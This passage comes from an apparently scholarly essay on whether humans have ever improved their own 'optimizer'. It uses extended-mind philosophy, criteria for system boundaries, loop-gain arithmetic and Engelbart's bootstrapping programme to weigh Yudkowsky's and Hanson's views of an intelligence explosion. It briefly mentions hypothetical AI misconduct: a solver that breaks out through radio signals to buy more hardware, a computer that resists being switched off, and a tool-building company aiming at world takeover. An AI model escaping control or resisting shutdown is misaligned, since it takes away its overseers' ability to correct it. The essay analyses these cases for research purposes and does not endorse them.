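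This answers the pencil joke, but it doesn't establish which kinds of coupling are close enough. For that, Clark relies on the conditions from Otto's case, which he and Chalmers based on intuitions about how people ordinarily talk about belief. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams (not Fred) and Maher also deny that the main argument for extended minds commits the fallacy, but they want a stricter condition, that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what its symbols mean. It is not obvious that Otto and his notebook do this together, rather than Otto doing it alone.

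Robert Rupert relies more on experimental psychology. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) defends the view that cognition is embedded, meaning that thinking goes on inside the organism but depends heavily, and often surprisingly, on things outside it. Rupert grants that fully understanding Otto's behaviour requires knowing about the notebook, but denies that this makes the notebook part of Otto's mind. Fully understanding Germany's invasion of Poland likewise requires knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, which was not part of the invasion.

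He also finds a dilemma in the conditions. Otto can call directory assistance whenever he likes, and he trusts what the operator tells him. The first three conditions would therefore imply that he already believes the correct phone number of every person listed, which is absurd. Adding the fourth condition avoids this, because Otto has never consciously accepted those numbers. But conscious acceptance happens in Otto's brain. If an entry counts as a belief only after that, it seems more natural to say that he uses the notebook than that it is part of him.

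Rupert's main evidence is that human memory has quirks that notebooks lack. In one kind of experiment, people learn a list of married couples, then hear that everyone has divorced and remarried and have to learn the new couples. They learn the second list more slowly because the old pairs get in the way. Somebody who had written both lists down would read from the second. People also remember a pair of words such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence linking them than if they read somebody else's. An entry in a notebook is equally easy to read whoever composed it. Rupert only reasoned about the notebook versions of these experiments, but it is hard to imagine them coming out differently. He concludes that memory and notebooks are different kinds of thing, and that psychologists would explain little by grouping them together.

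Defenders of extended cognition can answer that these differences are the reason tools are useful. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* quotes Wilson and Clark describing hybrid processes in which the inner and outer contributions are very different but deeply integrated. This is a reasonable answer to the experiments, but it weakens the case for Otto, which was persuasive because his notebook seemed to do what Inga's memory does. If the parts of a mind don't have to be alike, the argument depends again on how closely they are integrated, and Rupert can accept the close integration while still calling the notebook a tool.

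### Ship crews and scaffolds

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins applied a similar idea to groups in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995). His central example is a team navigating a large ship. Suppose two sailors each measure the direction of a landmark, and a third draws both lines on a chart. The ship is where the lines cross, but the first two sailors don't know where that is, and the third never looked at the landmarks. As Rupert summarizes him, Hutchins holds that such a team can remember, perceive and even show bias in testing hypotheses, and that it can be in a mental state that none of its members is in. Hutchins puts the boundary of the system where interaction becomes sparse, which need not be at anyone's skin.

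*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* separates this approach, called distributed cognition, from the extended mind. Research on extended minds is about whether a resource belongs to one person's cognitive system, while research on distributed cognition is about how people and their equipment share the work. Rupert sets groups aside because he thinks it is unclear whether they have mental states. By contrast, *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a criticism of Chalmers on the intelligence explosion, predicts that superhuman intelligence will emerge, but that it can do so only from a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies, not from an isolated AI improving itself.

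The philosopher Kim Sterelny prefers to think of minds as scaffolded. He argues that extended minds are a special case of what biologists call niche construction, in which animals change their surroundings in ways that then affect how they live, as beavers do with dams. Otto's notebook is unusual because he wrote it for himself and nobody else uses it. Most things that help people think, such as number systems, textbooks and schools, are the work of earlier generations and serve millions of people, so it would be strange to call them parts of any one person's mind. Tanesini (2022), in *Scaffolding Knowledge*, also prefers to describe Otto's notebook as scaffolding rather than extended knowledge, and considers scaffolds central to humanity's success in accumulating knowledge.

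Sterelny also objects that people don't seem to trust resources outside their heads automatically, since they have to guard them in a way that they don't have to guard their own memories. Parsell (2006) accepts that guarding is necessary but argues that it need not take extra attention, since people can leave some of it to their surroundings. A locked drawer would be an example.

Critics of the explosion argument can appeal to scaffolding without accepting that minds extend into tools. Sterelny attributes human reliance on cognitive tools partly to the extreme plasticity of human brains and partly to the rich surroundings in which children learn, with family support that lasts well into adolescence. Clark and Chalmers also think that brains develop around the tools people grow up with. A child who learns to read gains a skill that becomes part of how she thinks, even if no book is part of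 her mind. Yudkowsky's point that the brain's design hasn't changed still holds, but an adult's brain is the product of both that design and a childhood. Better schools can therefore improve the thinker by changing how the brain develops, though they don't enable anyone to redesign it.

### From extended minds to no distinction

Clark and Chalmers suggest that language may deserve as much credit for the "intellectual explosion" in recent human evolution as any change inside the brain, because it let people spread their thinking into the world. A critic could take this much further, to Chollet's slogan "We are our tools", and argue as follows:

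1. Some tools are parts of their users' minds.
2. Anyone who improves a part of a mind improves that mind.
3. The human mind is the optimizer that humans have supposedly never improved.
4. So people who improve those tools are improving the optimizer.
5. No sharp line separates those tools from all the others.
6. So there is no principled distinction between improving tools and improving the optimizer.

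The argument moves from a claim about some tools to a conclusion about all of them. On Clark and Chalmers's account, wheat is not part of anyone's mind, and neither are most scientific papers, because good scientists don't automatically trust what they read. (The Tetris argument covers more cases, since it concerns thinking and not belief. By that argument, long multiplication on paper is part of thinking even if the paper is thrown away immediately afterwards.) Clark replied to Adams and Aizawa that he and Chalmers had never claimed that extended minds were common, only that they would exist in circumstances that are fairly easy to imagine. Wheeler describes the hypothesis in Clark's 2008 book, *Supersizing the Mind*, as the claim that the mechanisms of mind sometimes extend beyond skull and skin. Someone who accepts all this counts some tools as part of the optimizer, but still distinguishes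 the optimizer from its other tools.

The new line is blurred in some cases, and a critic may take this as a reason to reject it. An address book that its owner consults most of the time, but not always, is neither clearly part of her mind nor clearly separate from it. Clark and Chalmers accept that such cases may have no definite answer, or that the answer may depend on the standards of whoever is asking, but they insist that the central cases are still clear. They are right, because a blurred line can still separate clear cases, as the line between day and night separates noon from midnight.

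The blurring does weaken Yudkowsky's case for setting the historical record aside. If human inventions fall along a range, with wheat at one end and Otto's notebook near the other, then some past changes went part of the way towards self-improvement, and they are some evidence of what happens when a system goes further.

The premise about improving parts is also too simple. If Otto buys a notebook with ten times as many pages, he may take longer to find the museum's address in it. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts*, warn that generative AI may reduce students' own cognitive activity by doing the work for them. As long as a student has the AI, a believer in extended minds can fairly reply that the combination is what matters, and that student and AI together may still think better than the student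 did alone.

A mind can change without changing how it searches. When Otto writes down another address, he acquires a belief, just as Inga does when she learns one. Yudkowsky would not count either as improving the optimizer, because he excludes what a mind has learned. Adding an index to the notebook is a better candidate, since it changes how Otto finds things. The distinction between a mind's methods and its knowledge therefore still applies when the mind includes a notebook.

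An index that cuts the time Otto needs to find an address from a minute to twenty seconds gets him to museums slightly sooner, but it may not make him any better at designing notebooks. Suppose he also keeps a list of every search that fails. After a month he notices that he keeps looking for people under their first names, so he makes a new notebook with an index of first names and a new list of failed searches. The first notebook has helped him make a better one, which may help him make a third. This would be true whether or not the notebooks are part of his mind. Rupert would call them all tools and expect the same improvements. Inga could practise memory tricks in her head for years without getting any better at inventing them.

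Extended cognition is also compatible with a protected level. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes a 2008 passage in which Clark writes that cognition is "organism centered even when it is not organism bound", and that the brain is still the core and currently the most active part. Yudkowsky could agree and treat that core as the protected level, but he would then need to show that it limits how far the rest can go. Chalmers suspects that it does, but supporting this claim requires evidence about how much each part contributes, which Otto's case doesn't provide.

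The weakest premise is that the optimizer is the mind. Natural selection is an optimizer but has no mind. A navigation team reliably finds the ship's position whether or not the team itself has mental states. Much of a mind may also be irrelevant to a particular search. Clark and Chalmers count Otto's belief about the museum as part of his mind, but it doesn't help him design notebooks.

Philosophers developed their tests for the boundary of the mind to answer questions that have no obvious bearing on how quickly a laboratory will improve its methods. Adams and Aizawa care whether a symbol has its meaning by convention, and Rupert cares which categories help psychologists explain memory. Better notebooks could speed up the laboratory's research enormously without being parts of anybody's mind, if Rupert is right, or improve a scientist's mind without helping her research, if Clark is. The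 boundary of an optimizer needs its own rule, perhaps one like mutual manipulability. Philosophers of science use that rule to decide what belongs to a mechanism, by checking whether changes to a part affect the whole and changes to the whole affect the part.

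## Whether an optimizer has a boundary that can be discovered

A chemist at a battery company is looking for an electrolyte, the liquid inside a battery, that allows faster charging. Her laptop runs a program that scores possible mixtures. She picks the promising ones, and two technicians in the company's laboratory make and test them. The company sells its batteries in a market where rival firms are also looking for better electrolytes. This arrangement keeps producing better electrolytes, so it contains an optimizer, which could be the chemist, the chemist with her laptop, the laboratory or the whole market. As with the programmer's compiler, which one it is affects whether a faster laptop counts as a better tool or a better optimizer.

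Sunehag would let us choose any of these boundaries as long as we kept to it. Other researchers have tried to find boundaries by examining how a system works. According to *Defining optimization*, a page on a research wiki, there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system, although people tend to feel they know one when they see it.

### Solving problems and steering the world

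Some of the disagreement about the laptop is over what "optimizer" means. *Two senses of "optimizer"*, a 2019 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, distinguishes systems that solve an optimization problem from systems that push their surroundings in some direction. A linear program solver, which finds the best values for some quantities under fixed constraints, solves problems without steering anything. Even if someone connected its output to a robot's motors, we would have no reason to expect the robot to pursue a goal. A simple learning agent that keeps a table of which actions have worked well steers its surroundings without necessarily running an optimization algorithm.

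The chemist's laptop solves problems and the chemist steers, so one person can call the laptop an optimizer and another can call it a tool without contradicting each other. Yudkowsky's description of an optimizer covers both solving problems and steering.

The post distinguishes solvers from steerers by comparing two computers. One solves very large linear programs quickly. The other solves linear programs and also tries to stop people from turning it off. They are clearly different, and the harmless one may be the better solver. The comparison responds to a possible objection that a computer has no sharp boundary, so a solver is just a steerer whose target lies inside the machine.

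That seems right for ordinary solvers. But a commenter under the post described a program that looks for a faster way to reach its answer and finds one, which is to make the computer's circuits emit radio signals, get onto the internet and buy more hardware. It would still be working on its original problem, but it would also be steering the world. The commenter accepted that some systems only solve problems, but thought the boundary becomes a problem once an AI can improve itself. The post's author answered that this depends on the system's design.

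### Where the links get weaker

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon, who worked on both organizations and early AI, proposed a way to find the parts of any complex system. His example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms are good insulators, and the partitions that divide each room into cubicles are poor ones. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours, the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the temperature is almost uniform throughout the building.

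If the cubicles are the same size, the temperature *T*ᵢ of cubicle *i* changes at the rate

d*T*ᵢ/d*t* = Σⱼ *r*ᵢⱼ(*T*ⱼ − *T*ᵢ)

where *r*ᵢⱼ measures how easily heat flows between cubicles *i* and *j*. Two cubicles on their own with *r* = 1 per hour will halve the difference between them in about 20 minutes. With *r* = 0.01 per hour, this takes about 35 hours. A system is nearly decomposable if one can sort its elements into groups so that *r* is large only within groups, and no link between groups is stronger than some small number ε. In the short run, each group then behaves almost independently. In the long run, each group responds to the others only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough.

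Simon thought that most social systems work like this, with departments in place of rooms. He would look for their parts by observing who interacts with whom, not who sits near whom. Suppose the chemist and her laptop exchange information hundreds of times an hour, while she talks to the technicians a few times a day and her company deals with suppliers a few times a month. The chemist and laptop then form a group within the laboratory, which is itself a group within the market. But the links within her brain are much denser than those between her fingers and the keyboard, so a strict enough ε would leave the laptop out.

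Simon admits that the number of nearly decomposable systems depends on the choice of ε, and that where we stop dividing a system is "somewhat arbitrary". The choice matters less when the links in a system differ greatly in strength. Typical covalent bonds, which hold atoms together in molecules, have energies of 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, while hydrogen bonds have about 10. In a substance with only these two kinds of bond, any threshold between 10 and 80 gives the same molecules. The chemist's links also differ by large factors, so a small change in ε would rarely move the boundary.

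Some systems don't divide into nested parts. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post criticizing Simon, gives labour unions and business lobby groups as examples, because they influence the state without being part of it and also influence other systems. Similarly, if volunteers from thirty laboratories maintain the chemist's scoring program, the group isn't part of any one laboratory.

A more serious difficulty is that a system can be strongly connected to something we would not call part of it. Kaplan (2012), in *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, borrows an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. A toaster depends heavily on its electricity supply, but the generator is not part of the toasting mechanism. If strength of connection alone set the boundary, the power station might count as part of the optimizer before the technicians did.

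### Testing in both directions

Craver's alternative is mutual manipulability, on which a part is a component of a whole if engaging the whole in its task changes the part, and changing the part changes what the whole does. The idea comes from how neuroscientists work. In the 1960s, researchers vibrated the skin of monkeys and found neurons that fired in time with the vibrations. Thirty years later, another group trained monkeys to compare the frequencies of two vibrations, then replaced one vibration with electrical stimulation of those neurons. The monkeys did just as well. The first experiment showed that the task affects the neurons and the second that the neurons affect performance, which together is strong evidence that the neurons are components.

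Kaplan applies the test to animals and their surroundings. A gecko grips a wall more strongly when the wall has higher surface energy, but gripping doesn't change the wall, so he counts the wall as a background condition. Bluefin tuna swim about seven times faster than their muscles alone should allow, partly because they exploit swirls in the water. Their tail flaps create some of those swirls, so he counts these as components of the swimming mechanism. Ocean currents driven by the weather are not components, since a tuna can't change them.

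Kaplan thinks Otto's notebook probably passes, since its entries affect where Otto goes and giving Otto something to remember would lead him to write in it. Kaplan notes that this is a thought experiment and that one would want real experiments.

The chemist's laptop easily passes the test, because changing the scoring program changes which electrolytes she finds, and giving her a new design problem changes what the laptop computes. The technicians and their test equipment pass for the same reasons. The electricity supply is like oxygen in Kaplan's example, since too little would stop the work but more would not improve it. Lithium prices affect which mixtures she tries, but her search has almost no effect on them, so the lithium market is background. It might become a component if her company bought a fifth of the world's lithium.

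This is probably the most useful proposal for finding an optimizer's boundary, since an experimenter can apply it without first defining a mind. Kaplan says that anything that passes the test is a component, but that something that fails may still be one. Yet he excludes gravity and the gecko's wall because they fail. In a footnote, he also sets aside changes that build up over generations, such as the accumulation of technology, which are the changes that Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about.

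Krickel's *Extended Cognition, The New Mechanists' Mutual Manipulability Criterion* shows that the mutual manipulability test is too permissive for philosophers of mind. Someone finding the exit of a maze uses her legs, and the legs pass the test in both directions, but nobody thinks this makes them part of her memory. Krickel therefore adds a further condition for cognitive components. Her objection matters less here, because an optimizer can include legs. But it shows that a part of an optimizer need not determine how the optimizer searches. A technician who pours liquids faster improves a component of the laboratory without changing which mixtures the laboratory considers.

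The test also requires us to say what the whole is doing before we look for its parts. Krickel points out that Craver requires components to lie within the space and time that the whole activity occupies. The technicians are inside "the laboratory's search for electrolytes" but perhaps not inside "the chemist's search for electrolytes".

### Statistical boundaries

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two other sets statistically. If *I* stands for the variables inside, *E* for those outside and *B* for the blanket, the condition is

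*p*(*I*, *E* | *B*) = *p*(*I* | *B*) *p*(*E* | *B*)

Once we know the Markov blanket *B*, learning about the external states *E* tells us nothing more about the internal states *I*. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have used Markov blankets to describe the boundary between an organism and its surroundings, with the organism's senses and actions as the blanket. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) mentions them as one way to make an agent's boundary precise.

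The philosopher Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues object that a Markov blanket is a feature of a statistical model, and that treating it as a physical boundary requires a further argument. Suppose the company's accountant builds a model in which battery sales determine the laboratory's budget, and the budget determines how many tests the technicians run. Once we know the budget, knowing the sales doesn't help us predict the number of tests, so the budget is a Markov blanket between them. But the budget is a number in a spreadsheet, not a physical boundary. If the technicians also read the sales figures and work harder when sales are poor, the budget doesn't fully separate the two, and a more detailed model would include this direct link.

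In a suitable model, the chemist has an approximate Markov blanket consisting of what she perceives and does. The chemist together with her laptop has another, which includes the laptop's network traffic. The laboratory has a third, which includes its deliveries, payments and messages. Each blanket marks a boundary, but being a blanket does not determine which boundary is the optimizer's.

### What would adapt

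*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with probability

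0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it heads left, the probability is 0.30. If an experimenter now puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it should start heading left. The mouse's rule for choosing depends on where the cheese tends to be. The experimenter can then check whether this is for the sake of the cheese by making the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. If the rule stops responding, the mouse was adapting because of what its choice would achieve. Kenton and colleagues turn such checks into an algorithm, and prove that it finds the right decisions and goals under certain assumptions, including that every agent chooses optimally.

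Under this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently for such a heater. Similarly, a trained AI whose policy no longer changes is generally not an agent, but the AI together with its training process is.

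Suppose battery buyers stop caring about charging speed and start paying for low weight. The chemist hears about this and looks for lighter materials. The laptop keeps scoring mixtures for charging speed until somebody changes the program, so it is an agent only in combination with whoever would change the program. If the program retrained itself every night on the latest sales, the laptop might be an agent without the chemist.

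The laboratory is harder to classify. When several agents share a goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake when a robot helps a human, and hope to correct it. It is less obviously a mistake for optimizers, since a team with one goal can find electrolytes whether or not it is one agent. The market contains many agents because rival firms have different goals.

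The results also depend on which variables the model includes. If the chemist's real goal is missing from the model, the algorithm may mislabel one of that goal's causes as her goal. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the choice of variables as a frame for modelling the system.

But not every model of a system is acceptable. Suppose an AI has two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model correctly shows two agents, because the actor is only following the critic's advice and the critic is only trying to predict accurately. A coarser model, also correct, shows one agent seeking reward. A third model, which includes the actor but doesn't treat it as an agent, looks reasonable but falsely implies that the system isn't trying to influence its reward.

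### Optimization without an optimizer

The proposals so far try to separate a system from its surroundings. Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, thinks we should often stop looking for a separate optimizer. He defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting arrangements towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, and keeps doing so when disturbed. The system includes both what does the optimizing and what is optimized.

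One of his examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by improving an estimate step by step. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program runs, the program still converges on the right answer. Another is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall overnight, the builders put it back. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but water that gets out doesn't go back in, so the bottle and cap are not an optimizing system.

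Yudkowsky measures optimization by how improbable the result is, while Flint looks mainly at how well the system recovers from disturbances. He also asks how separable an engine of optimization is from the thing it works on, a property he calls duality. A robot moving a vase is highly dual because it can cope if someone moves the vase, but a small change to its code may disable it. A tree regrows after losing branches, but it is not dual, because no part of it does the optimizing while the rest gets optimized. Even its DNA is not a separate engine, since DNA can do nothing without the rest of the cell, and damaging it in a few cells rarely affects the tree's growth.

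The AI researcher Daniel Filan asked whether the liver is an optimizer of bank balances, given that a person who loses their liver will stop earning money. Flint replies that such questions may have no answer, and compares them to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

On Flint's view, the laboratory and its materials are an optimizing system. If a technician spills a sample, somebody makes another, and if a thief takes the laptop, the chemist buys a new one. The system is also fairly easy to redirect, since a manager could email everyone to look for cheaper electrolytes instead. The chemist does more of the optimizing than the beakers do, but if she resigned, the company could hire someone else. The market is even less dual, meaning it is harder to divide into an optimizer and what it optimizes, because the search for better electrolytes would continue if the whole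 laboratory closed.

This is a problem for the idea of a protected level, which requires a part that does the optimizing. An AI that searches with a separate, unchanging algorithm has such a part. If a system is more like Flint's tree, we can still ask whether it is getting better at reaching its targets, but we may not be able to say whether the optimizer improved or only its products did.

Flint's definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, though only as a weak case. In a review published under the essay, a reader objects that the definition leaves out learning, which lets an agent reach its goal in many different worlds without knowing in advance which one it is in. This is a fair objection if the aim is to define agents. It also matters for the chemist, because much of her advantage over the ball comes from what she learns from failed mixtures.

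### Boundaries relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on a reference frame. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that we can't establish whether a system has any of these properties without first choosing a reference frame.

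The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might count as part of the person or as something the person is touching. Similarly, if a learning program uses a neural network, we can draw the agent's boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and the agent's best policy may differ as a result. Kenton and colleagues found that whether something is the source of its actions depends on the causal variables we choose. We could also say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees. And a program that always responds to the same input in the same way is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if we require its rule to change.

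Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof for later. They call the choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Their examples show that more than one frame is possible, but not that every frame is equally good. Saying that the chemist wants a faster-charging battery helps us predict what she will do tomorrow, while saying that a rock wants to roll downhill adds nothing to a prediction based on gravity. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain.

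### The verdicts compared

| Proposal | Chemist with laptop | Laboratory | Market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-decomposability | One group, unless the threshold is very strict | A looser group around it | Looser still, with some links that cut across firms |
| Mutual manipulability | The laptop is a component | The technicians and equipment are components | Background, unless the company can move prices |
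| Markov blankets | Has an approximate blanket | Has another | Has another, if the model includes things outside it |
| Adapting to changed effects | The chemist is an agent, the laptop only with whoever reprograms it | One agent if everyone shares a goal | Many agents |
| Optimizing system | Yes, with the chemist as most of the engine | Yes, and it can replace its members | Probably, with no clear engine |
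| Frame-dependence | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame | Depends on the frame |

The proposals conflict less than their definitions suggest. Under most of them, being part of the optimizer is a matter of degree. Links can be stronger or weaker, the company can have more or less influence on prices, and an engine can be more or less separate from what it works on. They also allow one optimizer to contain another, so the chemist, the laboratory and perhaps the market can all be optimizers at once, and there is no need to find a single true one.

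The choice between them depends on what we want to know. Suppose the company asks what it could change to find a better electrolyte within a month. The chemist, her laptop, the technicians and their equipment all matter, but the company has to take lithium prices as given. It could confirm that the laptop makes a difference by taking it away for a week. If a historian asks why batteries improved over thirty years, the laboratory may matter very little, because rivals would have made many of the same discoveries. Competition between firms and investors' choices among them would matter a great deal.

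The evidence therefore favours the purpose-relative reading of "principled". Yudkowsky is right that the chemist's brain has the same design as a Stone Age brain, and Hanson is right that the industry around her has improved its own methods of discovery, because they are describing different optimizers. A comparison between human history and a self-improving AI is fair only if it draws both boundaries in the same way, which rules out counting a data centre as part of the AI while counting the laboratory as one of the chemist's tools.

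## Measuring how much an improvement feeds back

Hanson asked why so few innovations should count as recursive. One answer is that nearly all of them are recursive, but most only slightly. Better compilers, breeding methods and notebooks all help people make further improvements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if the term covers any technology that contributes to its own improvement, it could apply to almost every technology since the dawn of humanity. It is then more useful to measure how recursive a change is than to classify it as recursive or not. The natural measure is the loop gain, *k*, which is how much further improvement one unit of improvement causes in the next round.

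### A compiler that optimizes itself

The compiler that Yudkowsky imagined running on its own source code has a loop gain of only 0.2, so its gains stop at 25%. A second pass can help if the compiler runs out of time before it has looked everywhere for savings, because a faster version will get further and may find some that the original missed. Without a time limit, a second pass should achieve nothing, because an optimizing compiler is supposed to make a program faster without changing what it does, so the faster compiler should find exactly the same savings as the slower one.

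Say the original compiler runs at speed 1 and finds savings that add 0.2 to its speed. Yudkowsky assumes that the savings are proportional to the amount of searching, while admitting that this is unrealistic. The speed *s* after each pass is then

*s*ₙ₊₁ = 1 + 0.2*s*ₙ

Starting from 1, the speed approaches

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25

More generally, if *k* is below 1, a first gain of *g* leads to a total gain of *g*/(1 − *k*). In the compiler, *g* and *k* both happen to be 0.2, which makes them easy to confuse. A first gain of 50% with a *k* of 0.2 adds up to 62.5%, while a first gain of only 5% with a *k* of 0.9 adds up to 50%. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

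Yudkowsky took *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. When *k* is close to 1, a tiny change in it makes a very large difference over many generations. Enrico Fermi's first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, ran with a *k* of 1.0006. At that value, 1,000 neutrons have about 400,000 descendants in the ten-thousandth generation, compared with two or three if *k* is 0.9994.

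Yudkowsky himself says the comparison has limits. Uranium atoms are much alike, but nobody can apply the same software improvement to the same line of code twice. Each improvement has to be a new one, and the next may be harder to find. The *k* of a self-improving AI would therefore be at best an average over many different improvements.

His real example of a system that ran out of improvements is EURISKO, a program that the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It used rules of thumb to solve problems such as designing fleets for a space war game, and it became champion of that game without having played a human before. It could also rewrite its rules, including the rules for rewriting rules, and Yudkowsky calls it more recursive than either humans or natural selection. But its improvements led to fewer and fewer new ones, and it stalled even though Lenat weeded out bad rules.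 If giving an optimizer access to its own protected parts were enough for an explosion, EURISKO should have had one.

Yudkowsky thinks EURISKO lacked insight, meaning abstract knowledge that makes a range of problems easier at once. Hanson objected that Lenat had his own theory of what went wrong, which led him to move on to Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge. On either explanation, access to its own rules did not make EURISKO good at improving them.

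### Engelbart's plan

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool. Its staff would improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve the set again, and continue until they could take over the world. Hanson wanted to know what would make such a plan believable. He thought Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse, had come closest to trying it.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report he wrote at the Stanford Research Institute, Engelbart looked for ways to make people better at solving complex problems. He thought this meant improving a system made up of a trained person and their language, artifacts and methods. He called it an H-LAM/T system, for "Human using Language, Artifacts, Methodology, in which he is Trained". Even writing a memo involves many smaller processes. Some happen in the writer's head and some in the typewriter,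 but most need both.

Engelbart thought the amplified intelligence belonged to the whole system, and remarked that in this sense people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries. He was not trying to raise anyone's native intelligence. He held this systems view 36 years before Clark and Chalmers wrote about Otto's notebook.

To find out how much thinking depends on tools, he made a pencil worse by tying it to a brick, then wrote with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and he had to make the letters bigger to write quickly. He wondered what would have become of record-keeping, and so of commerce and government, if this had been the best pencil anyone could make.

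Engelbart also imagined a tool better than the ones he had, a typewriter with a stylus that could copy passages from earlier drafts. A writer could put down thoughts in any order and easily rearrange them later. She could then keep more complicated notes, which would let her use more complicated methods. Engelbart expected one such invention to lead to changes throughout a person's way of working. If he was right, measuring only how much faster she types would miss most of the benefit.

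Engelbart also recommended that researchers help computer programmers first, partly because better programming would help the researchers build the next set of tools. According to *A Vision for Humanity*, the Doug Engelbart Institute's history of the programme, he made his own team the first test subjects and called the compounding effect "bootstrapping".

Four decades later, *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2003) described the idea in terms of three activities in an organization. A is its main work, B is improving how it does A, and C is improving how it does B. In a bakery, A would be baking bread, B would be buying a better oven, and C might be finding a quicker way to test new ovens. Engelbart said the returns on B eventually fall, but money spent on C could earn "a kind of compound return". Yang would count C as recursive because it changes the improvement procedure, even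 though it needs no change to anyone's brain.

In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals a working system with a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had seen early on that computers were unusually good for making better computers, knew in some detail what the tools would look like, and led a skilled team for years. Hanson thought these conditions were close to ideal for a takeoff driven by tools. The team didn't take over the world, and Hanson acknowledged that Engelbart never suggested it might. He asked what odds one should have given such a takeover at the time.

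### Why the mouse did not take over the world

Yudkowsky gave his full answer in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", in November 2008. He thought Engelbart had underestimated how much of thinking goes on in parts of the brain that people can't observe or adjust, and had wrongly imagined computers in the hands of people like himself. His example of what happens with ordinary users and organizations was the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. According to a well-known story, 43 people at Microsoft had a say in its design, and after more than a year of argument they had a couple of hundred lines of code and an unimpressive menu.

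He illustrates the first mistake with typing. Suppose Engelbart expects easy cutting and pasting to make writers 20% more productive, but has overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their work is struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2%. The software doesn't help with the rest of the work, which is thinking of good sentences and arguments, and which happens "in the shower" as much as at the keyboard. If typing takes a tenth of a writer's time, even software that made it instantaneous would let her write only about 11% more.

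The second calculation concerns where progress comes from. Engelbart's laboratory depended on other people for its chips, electricity and most of its scientific knowledge. If it produced only 1% of the progress it used, tools that made its own staff 50% more productive would speed up that progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky compares this to a reactor in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction.

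The two discounts multiply. If a tool helps with a tenth of the expected work, and the laboratory makes 1% of the progress it uses, then a hoped-for gain of 20% comes to 0.02%. Cunningham and colleagues use the same rule in their economic models. They measure each link in a loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities, so one weak link is enough to make the whole loop weak. If a 1% improvement in software makes programmers 0.5% more productive, and a 1% rise in their productivity speeds up software improvement by 0.4%, the strength of that loop is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

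Hanson questioned Yudkowsky's earlier estimate that having a computer gives a 10% advantage. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern office workers were only 10% more productive than those of 1950, "Even at the task of creating better computer tools?" Yudkowsky replied that 10% was a generous guess at how much computers enhance intelligence, and that they help far more with some problems, such as difficult integrals. He was concerned with "reinvestable improvement", the part that goes into making better tools. He doubted that computer science would be very far behind if nobody had invented the mouse, since some programmers still preferred Emacs, an old text editor that works without one.

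Yudkowsky is right that office productivity is the wrong measure, but his example of the mouse favors his argument. Computer science would be far behind without compilers, and nobody could lay out a modern chip, with its billions of transistors, using pencil and paper. For computing as a whole, the reinvestable part must be much larger than 2%. His percentages are also suppositions, and neither he nor Hanson had measured anything.

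A large improvement in toolmaking doesn't imply a large *k*. Computers may have made chip designers a thousand times more productive, but if each new generation of chips is much harder to design, progress won't necessarily accelerate. Hanson asks how much computers have helped so far, while *k* depends on whether each improvement leads to a larger or smaller one.

In his 2003 talk, Engelbart blamed the slow progress on markets, which favour better versions of existing products, and on the industry's obsession with ease of use. A tricycle is easier to ride than a bicycle, he pointed out, but learning to ride a bicycle is well worth the effort. *A Vision for Humanity* adds that he regarded the human side of the system, including people's customs, skills and ways of organizing, as the biggest limiting factor. His diagnosis partly matches Yudkowsky's, since both blame something about people that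 better software didn't change. But customs and skills can change without surgery, so Engelbart had more reason than Yudkowsky to think the obstacle was temporary.

### A toy model of minds and tools

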